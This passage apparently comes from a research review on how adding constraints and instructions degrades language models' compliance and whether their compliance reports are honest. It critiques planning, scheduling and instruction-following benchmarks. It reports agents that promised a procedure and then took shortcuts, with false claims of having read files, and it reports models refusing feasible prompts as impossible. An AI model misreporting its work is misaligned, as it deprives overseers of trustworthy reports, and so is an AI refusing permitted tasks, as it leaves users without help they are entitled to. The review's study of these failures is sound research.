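| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 70% at every level of the synthetic sets but not in the data centre. The breakpoints are imprecise because each level has only ten problems. If levels are judged separately, a model that solves a steady 90% of problems has about a 92% chance of dropping below 70% by chance somewhere in 200 levels. But the change also appears in a weighted average over all the levels, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the higher ones. From the harder synthetic set to the data centre, o3 fell from 0.931 to 0.214 and GPT-5 from 0.924 to 0.661, while Grok 4 rose from 0.183 to 0.483.

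The two sets have the same numbers of precedence constraints and the same probabilities for the other types, so counting constraints can't explain these changes. The data-centre problems have their own bottlenecks, such as a single forklift that many tasks need. Jain and Wetter suggest that the difficulty comes from combining such equipment with maintenance periods and deadlines. Unlike a simple count, constrainedness would account for how much each constraint rules out.

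Adding precedence constraints can't by itself make one of these projects impossible. Jain and Wetter's method prevents loops, so someone could always do the tasks one at a time in a permitted order, and a program can find such an order quickly. The precedence-only problems therefore have no satisfiability threshold. In *Phase transitions in project scheduling*, Herroelen and De Reyck (1999) had already compared measures that might control the difficulty of project scheduling, including measures of resources and of the precedence network's complexity. Difficulty seemed to change continuously with the network measures.

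Deadlines and unavailable resources can make a project impossible, but Jain and Wetter discarded every problem for which a solver found no schedule. Their test therefore can't show whether a model would recognise an impossible project. Both work for Labelbox, which sells data for training AI models and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that more training data might fix.

### Difficulty beyond the number of constraints

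In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of business problems, such as routing vehicles, packing bins and choosing where to build warehouses. They gave six models 200 problems, 20 from each of ten areas, and a program checked every constraint. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the constraints in 65.0% of problems. It also came within 0.1% of the best possible cost or profit in 30.5%, more than any other model.

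Difficulty depended on the type of problem. On average, models met all the constraints in 85.0% of warehouse problems but only 0.8% of crew-assignment problems (one valid answer in 120 attempts). Tso and colleagues explain that each crew constraint is easy to meet alone, but coverage, workload and qualification rules affect one another. Which problems were difficult also varied by model. GPT-5.2 produced valid vehicle routes in 80% of attempts, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.6.

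These problems are all solvable too, but impossible ones are easy to create because the solver proves the best possible cost. If the cheapest valid roster costs 4,120 euros, a request for a roster costing at most 4,120 euros can be satisfied, and lowering the limit by one euro makes it impossible. The two requests form a matched pair. The checker also recalculates the cost or profit of every answer and ignores any figure the model gives, so comparing the two figures would be an easy way to test the model's self-reports.

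Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, translated 1,132 established scheduling problems into ordinary language and gave them to 13 models. GPT-5.5 did best, producing valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems, while the average across models was 15.2%. The breakdown of GPT-5.5's results shows that the number of constraints is a poor predictor of difficulty.

| Type of problem | Average number of constraints | Valid schedules from GPT-5.5 |
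|---|---|---|
| Nurse scheduling | 30 | 91% |
| Nurse rostering with more complex rules | 107 | 64% |
| University timetabling | 157 | 5% |
| Projects with one way to do each task | 322 | 22% |
| Jobs sharing machines in a fixed order | 696 | 98% |
| Projects with several ways to do each task | 740 | 57% |

The 22% for projects with one way to do each task is especially surprising. These projects have no deadline, so doing the tasks one at a time in a permitted order gives a valid schedule. A shortage of valid schedules therefore can't explain the failures. But models also had to finish the project as early as possible, and GPT-5.5 may have made mistakes when it tried to overlap tasks. A tester who wants to know how many constraints a model can meet should either not ask for the best answer or score that separately from whether the answer meets the constraints.

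Wording also affected the results. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 84.0% of 470 problems in their plain version, but on 61.5% of the same problems when the constraints were reordered and the theme and phrasing were changed. When Sharma and Sharma changed only the order of the constraints, the violation rate changed by more than random variation would explain in five of the 13 models, not including GPT-5.5.

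### One added sentence

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured how a single extra instruction affects planning. They used 100 problems from Blocksworld and 100 from a game in which the player has to find a coin in a house. They added one constraint to each problem, with an average length of about 16 words. This often halved the share of correct plans. For Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested, the share fell by around 30%.

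The effect is large, but it doesn't measure density, because the added sentences changed the problems in different ways. In the example with the red, blue and yellow blocks, one sentence requires the arm to move the yellow block immediately after the red one, which lengthens the plan from four steps to six. Another changes the goal to having all three blocks on the table, which shortens the plan to two steps. A third forbids stacks higher than one block, so no plan can work. A model may fail because it misses an unusual sentence or doesn't infer its consequences, even when the sentence makes the problem easier.

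The extra sentence again caused large drops in performance even when models translated the problems into a formal language for a conventional planner to solve. Hazra and colleagues had reached nearly 100% with a solver because a menu converts directly into clauses, but a rule about which block must move next may require the model to invent new state variables. If the model gets the translation wrong, the planner will solve a different problem from the one given.

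### Plans for problems that have none

Language models have become much better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models and conventional planners 360 newly created tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks, Gemini's performance fell but remained competitive.

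Researchers were testing models on unsolvable problems before models could plan this well. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues examined OpenAI's claim that o1, its first reasoning model, could recognise such problems. They found that o1-preview identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. In a version with meaningless names, it identified 16%, returned an empty plan for 5%, and gave a full plan that couldn't work for the remaining 79%. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems in this version unsolvable.

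When o1-preview claimed that a problem was unsolvable, the claim was therefore weak evidence. If half the problems in a test were unsolvable, these rates imply that only about 58% of such claims would be right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The prompt may have encouraged models to offer plans. In an example from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same model, o1-preview was instructed to give a plan as a sequence of actions and nothing else. It correctly replied that no plan existed, which broke the format instruction. If other tests used similar wording, the model may have produced some of the impossible plans because it was following the required format.

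Later studies found similar problems in other models. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) generated planning problems automatically, and every model it tested had difficulty recognising when a problem had no solution. The study examined several features of the problems, including the number of goals and how closely actions depended on one another, but none consistently predicted this failure across models and prompts. A tester therefore can't assume that increasing such a feature will make unsolvable problems steadily harder to recognise.

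*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) tried to train models to recognise unsolvable problems. One test was the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. Half of the 362,880 arrangements can reach a given goal, and swapping any two tiles makes a solvable arrangement unsolvable. The rule is simple enough to apply by hand, yet one model recognised none of the unsolvable arrangements. Training worked better on logic-grid puzzles, where it raised the share of unsolvable cases a model detected from 36.0% to 47.3%.

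The most recent results, in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), show a much stronger tendency to attempt a plan. Across different models and prompting methods, systems recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in 1 of 1,440 attempts, so their claims of impossibility, unlike o1-preview's, were rare but nearly always right.

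The 360 attempts cover only ten tasks, and one of these accounted for 13 of the 22 detections by systems that wrote a complete plan in advance. In that task, a robot had to move balls but none of its grippers could pick one up, so the obstacle was unusually easy to see. The best combinations of model and method recognised four of the ten tasks. One of them used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the strongest current models may have higher rates.

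When systems acting step by step failed to recognise that a task was impossible, about nine in ten of their attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. A simulator can detect this kind of error immediately. A model might also detect it, since *LLM-BabyBench* found that the strongest models could accurately simulate action sequences that were too long for them to plan reliably.

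A model that gives an impossible plan may be offering its best attempt at a task it was told to complete, without claiming that the plan works, so the plan is not necessarily a false compliance report. To measure honesty, a tester would have to ask separately whether the plan works and, as with formulas, distinguish "I found no plan" from "no plan exists". Rintanen's planner could justify only the first answer for the larger problems, and a language model may often be in the same position.

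## How success falls as instructions are added

An essay has no fixed list of variables to divide the number of instructions by, so researchers who study written instructions usually just count them. Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, varies the count from 1 to 12. It has 36 types of instruction, such as writing an exact number of sentences, avoiding a letter, starting sentences in alphabetical order or including correct sums. A generator combines a topic with a random set of instructions, fills in details such as the number of sentences, and discards any set that it recognises as contradictory. Fifteen models answered 4,527 of these prompts. Programs then made 369,753 checks of individual instructions without using a language model.

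### Two pass rates

Suppose there are m answers to prompts with k instructions each. Let s_ij be 1 if answer i meets instruction j, and 0 if it doesn't. The two pass rates are

per-instruction pass rate = (sum of all the s_ij) / (m × k)

all-instructions pass rate = (sum over answers of s_i1 × s_i2 × … × s_ik) / m.

The product for an answer is 1 only if the answer meets every instruction. If one answer meets all four of its instructions and another meets three of its four, the per-instruction pass rate is 87.5% and the all-instructions pass rate is 50%.

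Averaged across the models, the per-instruction pass rate fell gradually and stayed close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Each added instruction therefore lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight instructions, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The rate of following every instruction fell much faster, from about 71% with one instruction to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. With eight instructions, models still met about 41% of the individual instructions.

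The table shows the per-instruction pass rate for six of the models. The last column is each model's rate at eight instructions raised to the eighth power, which is how often the model would meet all eight if every instruction had that pass rate and failures were independent.

| Model | 1 instruction | 8 instructions | 12 instructions | All 8, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 17% |
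| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 0.007% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 11.6% | Under 0.0001% |

The average curve is smooth, but the curves for individual models differ greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better than Llama 3.1 405B with one instruction and worse with eight. GPT-5.5 met every instruction in at least half of its answers until the count reached seven, while 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three instructions or fewer.

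Some of these differences come from the set-up. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, but Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384. It ranked second with the larger limit, but had ranked tenth with the smaller one. The prompt also told models to put the answer between tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the programs graded the whole response, including any reasoning in it.

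The type of instruction also mattered. Models nearly always avoided a banned word when that was the only instruction, and they still did so 90% of the time on average across all instruction counts. For an exact number of sentences, the rate fell from almost 100% to 54%. Vasileva found that success declined fastest for instructions a model has to keep track of throughout the answer. Failures on these were often near misses. Answers told to use no word twice scored 79% with partial credit, but only 28% of them passed. A model that checks such an answer superficially could easily mistake it for a success.

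The grading programs made mistakes too. In an audit of about 56,000 failures from an earlier version of the benchmark, around 10% were doubtful. In nearly two-thirds of those, the model wrote a compliant text but then added a note that broke an instruction, such as a statement that the text avoids the letter "j", which itself contains a "j". The answer tags keep such notes out of the graded text. A test of honesty needs the same separation, because otherwise a truthful compliance report could make a compliant answer fail.

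### A steady decline with no critical point

Vasileva calls the growing gap between the two pass rates a phase transition, but adds that, unlike the one in satisfiability, it doesn't require constraints to interact. Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each instruction is enough to produce it. If a model meets each instruction 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all k instructions with probability 0.95^k. That is 60% for 10 instructions, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. Each added instruction lowers the probability by 5% of its previous value, so no particular number of instructions is critical.

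Success drops below half at the fourteenth instruction for this model, and at the sixty-ninth for a model that follows each instruction 99% of the time. This halfway point depends on the model's reliability, so a perfectly reliable model would score 100% on any number of compatible instructions. The satisfiability threshold, by contrast, depends only on the formulas. Past that threshold, even a perfect solver fails because no solution exists.

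The decline also differs in shape from the switch in random 3-SAT, which gets sharper as formulas grow. Under the multiplication rule, greater reliability stretches the curve without making it sharper. Success always drops to 10% at about 22 times the number of instructions at which it is 90%. It falls from 90% to 10% between about 2 and 45 instructions for the 95% model, and between about 10 and 229 for the 99% model.

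Real models' success rates fall faster than 0.95^k because the pass rate for each instruction also falls as more are added. This makes the curve steeper but doesn't give it a critical point. Testers can add instructions to produce more failures, but the point where a model starts failing doesn't show that solutions are becoming scarce.

### Whether failures are independent

The multiplication rule assumes that an answer that fails one instruction is no more or less likely to fail another. To test this, Vasileva calculated φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, for 601 pairs of instructions. φ is 0 when the outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always match. The average was only 0.067. The highest values were for pairs of instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic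 made from the first letters of the sentences.

Multiplying the pooled averages underestimates how often all eight instructions succeed together. Eight independent instructions with a pass rate of 40.7% each would all succeed 0.407^8 of the time, or about 0.08%. The observed rate is 5.7%, more than 70 times as high. To match the observed rate, eight equally difficult independent instructions would each need a pass rate of about 70%.

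Differences between models explain part of the gap. If the last column of the table is calculated for each of the 15 models, the results average about 1.5%, roughly 20 times the figure from the pooled average. GPT-5.5 alone contributes three-quarters of that 1.5%. When a few models are much better than the rest, they account for nearly all the complete successes, and an average pass rate doesn't show this.

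Differences between prompts have the same effect. Suppose a model meets each instruction 95% of the time in half of its prompts and 30% of the time in the other half. Its average is 62.5%, and 0.625^8 is about 2%. But it gets all eight right in 66% of the easier prompts and almost none of the harder ones, or 33% overall. (Mixing easy and hard instructions *within* each prompt has the opposite effect, because one hard instruction is enough to spoil an answer.)

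Individual models also followed all their instructions more often than multiplying their per-instruction pass rates would predict. With five instructions, Claude 4.7 Opus had a per-instruction pass rate of 80.2%. If failures were independent, it would meet all five in about 33% of answers, but it did so in at least half. Differences between prompts contribute to this gap, as do failures that affect a whole answer. A refusal fails almost every instruction, and an answer without tags can too.

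Even weak correlations add up over eight instructions. In a standard model where every pair has a correlation of 0.067, eight instructions that each have a 40.7% pass rate all succeed about 0.5% of the time, six times as often as if they were independent. The multiplication rule can therefore underestimate how often all the instructions succeed, even when failures look nearly independent in pairs.

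One of Vasileva's comparisons shows how the choice of baseline can mislead. Even for prompts with only one instruction, the all-instructions pass rate was 26 percentage points above the prediction from independence. With one instruction there are no pass rates to multiply together, so the difference must come from the baseline, which used each instruction's average pass rate across all prompts, including the long ones where it was lower.

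In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) took 216 writing tasks and gave each one between 1 and 10 compatible instructions, so the task stayed the same as instructions were added. They then predicted how often six models would follow all ten. Multiplying the pass rates of the instructions when each appeared alone gave predictions that were off by 34 percentage points on average. Using the pass rates when each appeared with nine others reduced the error to 2 points. Each instruction is therefore harder to follow alongside others, but once that is taken into account, multiplying pass rates works well for this set of instructions.

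The same study shows why programs should do the grading. Among answers that had to follow five instructions, the programs found that 57.4% followed them all, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, passed 81.5%. The gap grew as instructions were added.

Instructions can also interfere with one another without being contradictory. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on MOSAIC, a set of 4,000 prompts for business writing with 1 to 20 instructions each. For nearly all the models, answers that included the required keywords were less likely to reach the required level of readability. Llama models followed instructions better near the start of the list, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed them better near the end. Compliance was erratic between 7 and 15 instructions, and above 15 it dropped for nearly every model.

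Vasileva found almost no such conflicts and no consistent effect of position. The two studies used different instructions, and Vasileva's generator removed combinations it recognised as incompatible, so its design partly explains why so few conflicts appeared. Purpura and colleagues also graded more loosely in MOSAIC, using a language model to judge the less mechanical instructions and counting any score of at least half as a pass.

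### When instructions rule each other out

Vasileva estimated the share of random combinations of instructions that the generator rejects, which gives a rough idea of how quickly written instructions become impossible to follow together as more are added. The last column of the table shows what that share would be if every pair of instructions had an independent 6.2% chance of clashing.

| Instructions | Pairs | Rejected | Predicted from clashing pairs |
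|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 98% | 99% |

The close match suggests that the rise comes mainly from the growing number of pairs. Twelve instructions have eleven times as many pairs as four, and a single clashing pair makes a combination impossible. In a typical clash, one instruction requires several numbers written as digits and another forbids digits.

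In 3-SAT, by contrast, a contradiction needs at least eight clauses, as with the eight diners, and near the threshold in a large formula it usually involves a great many. A few of the generator's rules also cover groups of more than two instructions. For example, the generator rejects a request for exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each, although any two of those instructions are compatible.

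The rejection rate, however, depends on which 36 types of instruction are in the pool and what details the generator fills in, so it is not a measured threshold. If the pool had twice as many instructions about exact counts, more combinations would clash. The rate also rises gradually, and the experiment has no equivalent of enlarging a formula to see whether the switch gets sharper.

The generator also can't reliably tell possible prompts from impossible ones. It checks for known conflicts from a list and doesn't search for an answer that satisfies every instruction. Some of its rules, such as the one that keeps numbered lists away from instructions about how many numbers to include, exist only because of limits in the grading programs. It can miss contradictions too. Vasileva deliberately wrote 57 impossible prompts but counts 444 in the results. The other 387 apparently came from the 4,470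 ordinary prompts that the generator had accepted.

Some prompts counted as possible may still be impossible. A solver can determine whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, but no program can search every essay, so the only simple way to prove that a set of instructions is satisfiable is to produce a text that meets them all.

### What models do with impossible prompts

No answer to any of the 444 impossible prompts passed every check. Vasileva describes this as "zero hallucinated compliance", but no answer could have passed, so the result shows only that the grading programs are consistent. The models were not asked to report whether they had complied.

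The answers show which of the contradictory instructions models did not follow. The table lists four of the contradictions, with the share of answers that met each side.

| More often met | Share | Less often met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | Avoid a letter that those words contain | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | Include a set number of integers | 0% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 7% |
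| Put six animals in order | 33% | Avoid "r", which is in all six names | 7% |

Models still favored required words over letter bans when the contradiction was hidden among up to six other instructions. Vasileva suggests that models protect whichever instruction they have put more planning into, though the evidence for the animal puzzle comes from only three prompts. A simpler explanation is that some instructions are easier to meet by accident. Adding "telephone" to an essay takes one word, whereas any word could break a ban on "e". Ordinary prose also tends to have few digits and sentences of mixed length. The results therefore don't show that models noticed the contradictions and chose which instruction to follow.

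Prompts with many conflicting instructions showed much the same pattern as prompts whose instructions could all be followed. Models nearly always avoided a banned word but rarely hit an exact character count.

### Calling a possible prompt impossible

Some models made the opposite mistake and refused prompts that counted as possible. Refusals made up about half of the failures on these prompts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and less than 1% for the Llama models and Grok 4.1. Vasileva suggests that stronger models are better at telling an impossible task from a difficult one, and that training has taught some models to refuse more readily than others.

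These refusals make it harder to compare the models' honesty. A model that refuses half of the prompts it would have failed does not report success on them, so its false-report rate may look low even if the reason it gives, that the instructions conflict, is false. Some of the refusals may also be correct, given how many impossible prompts the generator let through.

A safety filter blocked 340 of the prompts for Claude 4.7 Opus, and Vasileva left these out of the scores. We can't tell from a blocked prompt whether the model judged the task possible.

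### Planning, correcting and trying again

Planning before writing, which should help if failures come from poor organisation, made practically no difference to the rate of decline. Vasileva had three models plan first, and compared the results with those from prompts of the same length that didn't ask for a plan. Each added instruction reduced the per-instruction pass rate to 95.2% of its previous value with a plan and 94.8% without. A larger token limit made a clearer difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-instructions pass rate first fell below half at three instructions in the original test, but at five in the comparison condition, which had the larger limit and no plan.

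In another experiment, models received their own answers back to check and revise. This raised the all-instructions pass rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and made no difference for Claude 4.7 Opus. A revision may fail because the model missed the mistake or because it found the mistake but couldn't fix it. A false report would be excusable only if the model missed the mistake, and collecting a compliance report before the revision would help distinguish the two cases.

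Retrying helped too, but less than it should have if each attempt were a fresh draw. If a model succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five attempts were independent and each had a 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. The measured gain from five attempts peaked at 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with a predicted 51 to 54. The five answers almost always differed in wording, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. This supports the idea that prompts differ greatly in difficulty, and that these differences explain part of the gap between 5.7% and 0.08%. It also means that five answers to one prompt are much weaker evidence about a model than answers to five different prompts.

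### Thousands of required words

The number of instructions a model can follow depends heavily on what they are. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When asked for all 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which varies both prompt format and the number of instructions, cites IFScale as one of several independent demonstrations that compliance falls as instructions are added.

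The limit has since risen considerably. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reran the test and found that newer models could include all 500 words. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, then extended the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where the models began to fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when given 5,000.

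The same model, GPT-5.5, met all of Vasileva's instructions less than half the time when there were seven. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50 and would fail a test that required all of them. If failures were independent, a model would need to include each word 99.986% of the time to have an even chance of including all 5,000. Instructions to include words are also much easier to combine. A model can add one required word without disturbing the others, but changing a sentence may break a word count, an alphabetical order and an acrostic at once.

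Adding required words also can't make IFScale's task impossible, because the report can always be longer. But a report limited to 400 words couldn't contain 500 different required words. The same list could therefore be easy or impossible depending on one other instruction, which a count of instructions doesn't capture.

At the highest counts, models sometimes failed in ways that an average score doesn't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or none of the report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped and explained that a report with 4,000 required terms "cannot be produced in full within the practical response limits", even though it averaged 99% with 5,000. It honestly disclosed that the report was incomplete, but its claim about the limits was wrong, or at least exaggerated.

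Models score lower on tests with more varied instructions. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, which uses 58 types of instruction unlike those in older tests, lists Grok 4.3 as the best model, with 83.3%. Nobody appears to have published results on any of these tests for the flagship models released in late 2026.

### The same request in other words

A model that nearly always passes a test can fail when the request changes slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval, a widely used set of 541 prompts that mostly have one or two instructions each. It adds nine variants of each prompt. Three rephrase it, three add an instruction that doesn't count towards the score, and three change a detail such as the required number of words. In the new version, IFEval++, a model gets credit only if it passes the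 original prompt and all nine variants.

GPT-5, the most reliable of 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them. The least reliable model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

These falls are smaller than they would be if failures were independent. If GPT-5 had a separate 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time. The same calculation with Qwen3-0.6B's pass rate gives 0.4%. Failures cluster on particular requests here too, but far from completely, so one wording can't show whether a model handles a request reliably. As with scrambled formulas, a tester should use several wordings of each set of instructions and count their average as one result.

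## What tests of models' compliance reports have found

Vasileva's experiments produced thousands of answers that broke at least one instruction, but they didn't require the models to report whether they had complied. Other researchers have asked models to judge a finished answer, or have compared what models said about their procedure or rules with what they did. None of these studies raised difficulty step by step while collecting the reports, as a density-based test would.

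### Confidence in a finished answer

*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model's confidence in an answer reflects whether the answer follows the instructions. It compares several ways of measuring confidence, including asking the model directly and reading it from the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

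They scored each method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that follows its instructions gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Such scores are hard to interpret on ordinary benchmarks because an answer that breaks an instruction may also be longer or worse in other ways, and a model's confidence may reflect those differences instead. Heo and colleagues therefore built a controlled set in which GPT-4 wrote both compliant and non-compliant answers, with obvious errors at one level of difficulty and subtle errors at the other. The methods they tested had trouble, especially with subtle errors. Using models' internal states worked somewhat better than the other methods but was still inadequate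 in the harder cases.

Those two levels differ in how easy an error is to see, whereas raising density would make the instructions harder to follow. In the controlled set, the models also judged GPT-4's writing rather than their own. A model may find its own mistakes harder to spot, since whatever caused a mistake could also affect its check for mistakes.

A high AUROC doesn't rule out false reports either. Suppose a model gives every compliant answer a confidence of 9 out of 10 and every non-compliant answer an 8. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, but it still rates every failure as probably compliant. If it had to answer yes or no, its false-report rate could be 100%. AUROC measures how well the confidence scores separate compliant answers from non-compliant ones, while the false-report rate also depends on how low the model's confidence must be before it reports a failure.

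A related study from Apple, *Do LLMs Know Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, found a pattern in models' internal states that was linked to success in following instructions. Shifting the internal states along this pattern made models follow instructions more often. The pattern carried over to new tasks but not to new types of instruction. It was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty, so a detector based on it might react to a change in wording but miss the effect of a rise in constraint density.

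Repeating these experiments with current models would also require harder prompts, because they fail too few of the prompts in the IFEval benchmark. Dong and colleagues measured a 95.9% pass rate for GPT-5, or about 22 failed answers out of 541. If the model misreported half of those failures, the 95% margin of error on its false-report rate would be about plus or minus 21 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues varied one kind of instruction in small steps but did not ask for compliance reports. They took 48 prompts with a length requirement and changed the requested number of words from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, trying each length with "at least", "at most" and "around". This gave 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. Its success depended heavily on the number requested, and "around" was especially hard. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. Small steps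 in an instruction may therefore change difficulty unevenly, so a tester would need to measure failures at each step before comparing reports.

### Models checking their own solutions

Asking a model to criticise and revise its own work was popular in 2023, partly because checking an answer seemed easier than producing one. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested the idea on graph colouring. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them, and the content of the criticism it received made little difference to its revisions. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) extended the work to planning and other puzzles. GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it critiqued its own answers, but improved substantially when a reliable checker critiqued them.

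GPT-4 evidently had difficulty checking answers even to some small problems that a computer can check easily. One sample network in the 2024 paper has 14 points and 17 links, and the task is to colour it with three colours. Checking a colouring takes only 17 comparisons, one for each link. Of the 4.8 million possible colourings, 3,456 work, or about one in 1,400. Each point has 2.4 links on average, about half the threshold of 4.6 for three colours.

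A model that revises a colouring until it judges the colouring correct may accept a bad one, in which case it stops too early and would falsely report success. It may also reject a good colouring, which risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Final accuracy combines both mistakes, but only the first produces a false report of compliance.

The 2023 study did not increase the size or density of its networks in controlled steps. It included each possible link with probability 0.4 and kept only networks that could be drawn without crossing links. Before that filter, each point has an average of 3.6 links in a 10-point network and 7.6 in a 20-point network. Density therefore increases with size until the filter begins to reject the denser networks.

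Reasoning models have since improved a great deal. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) found that they decisively outperformed standard models, though they still had some trouble exploring alternatives. That study tested checking only as part of solving. The leading models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested could recognise a faulty step on its own, but checking a whole answer may still be harder. In Vasileva's experiment, Claude 4.7 Opus's writing did not improve when the model checked and revised it.

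### Promises about procedure

Shin investigated whether models use the method they agree to use. The ten sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4 promised to open files one at a time and then took a shortcut come from a project with 13 experiments and 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models checked a set of 50 files under four versions of the prompt, ten times each. The table shows the average percentage of files that each model opened individually.

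| Model | Default | Batch reading forbidden | Deadline tomorrow | Senior auditor asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

The zeros in the default column, the study's main result, may not all represent broken promises. Shin introduces the study with an explicit instruction to open each file individually, but gives the default prompt only as "check these files". If the instruction didn't appear elsewhere in the conversation, models that read the files in a batch broke no rule. A deadline alone also seems unlikely to make models work more slowly, so the other prompts may have specified the method more clearly.

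When Shin explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o still opened none individually, which is much stronger evidence of disobedience than its default result. Under the default prompt, a single mid-session correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions. Removing the tools for batch reading raised the average from 0% to 74.7%, although Llama reached only 24%.

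Compliance also varied with the type of procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but they masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, even though no batch tool offered a shortcut. Shin argues that training rewards the text people see, so models learn to write explanations but not to carry out steps people don't see. This explanation fits the results, but the tasks differ in other ways, and Shin did not compare models whose original training had rewarded different things.

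Shin presents a theorem that a gap between what models promise and what they do is inevitable when training rewards only text. The proof shows that two ways of acting can earn the same reward, so training could produce either. To conclude that models will end up with the worse one, Shin assumes that training pushes the rate of promised compliance towards 100% while actions favour shortcuts. The theorem therefore explains how a gap could arise but doesn't prove that one is inevitable.

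All sessions in the main experiment were the same size, so they can't show whether models break more promises as the work grows. A tester could check this by varying the number of files from 5 to 500 while keeping the instruction the same. The models are also older, and all the experiments come from a single author. But Smyth and colleagues independently found similar false claims by agents that had left files unread.

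### Whether text alone can reveal a broken promise

Shin also claims to prove that no person or model, "present or future", can detect the gap from text alone. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a message can't add information about something beyond what the message already contained.

Let B be 1 if a model followed the required procedure and 0 if it didn't, and let p be the probability that it did, given the text Y it wrote. Shin's theorem concerns the residual

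B − p(Y),

which is the part of the behaviour that the text fails to predict. The proof assumes that this residual is statistically independent of the text, and then concludes that no reader of the text can recover it. The inequality does little work here, because the assumption already contains the conclusion.

For a yes-or-no outcome, assuming that the residual is independent of the text is also very restrictive. Suppose models that write "I checked all the files in one batch" followed the procedure 5% of the time, and models that write "I opened each file" followed it 60% of the time. The residual is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability of compliance given the text, so it is either 0.95 or −0.05 after the first message and either 0.4 or −0.6 after the second. Its possible values therefore depend on the text. Independence holds only if every message implies the same probability of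 compliance or if the text always shows whether the model complied. The theorem therefore can't rule out that some reports contain useful clues.

The compliance gap also doesn't depend on the residual, because Shin defines the gap as the rate of promised compliance minus the rate of actual compliance, and the residual averages out to zero across sessions. If a tester knew from logged sessions that "I opened each file" is true 60% of the time, they could estimate the gap in new sessions from the reports alone, as long as the models' behavior hadn't changed.

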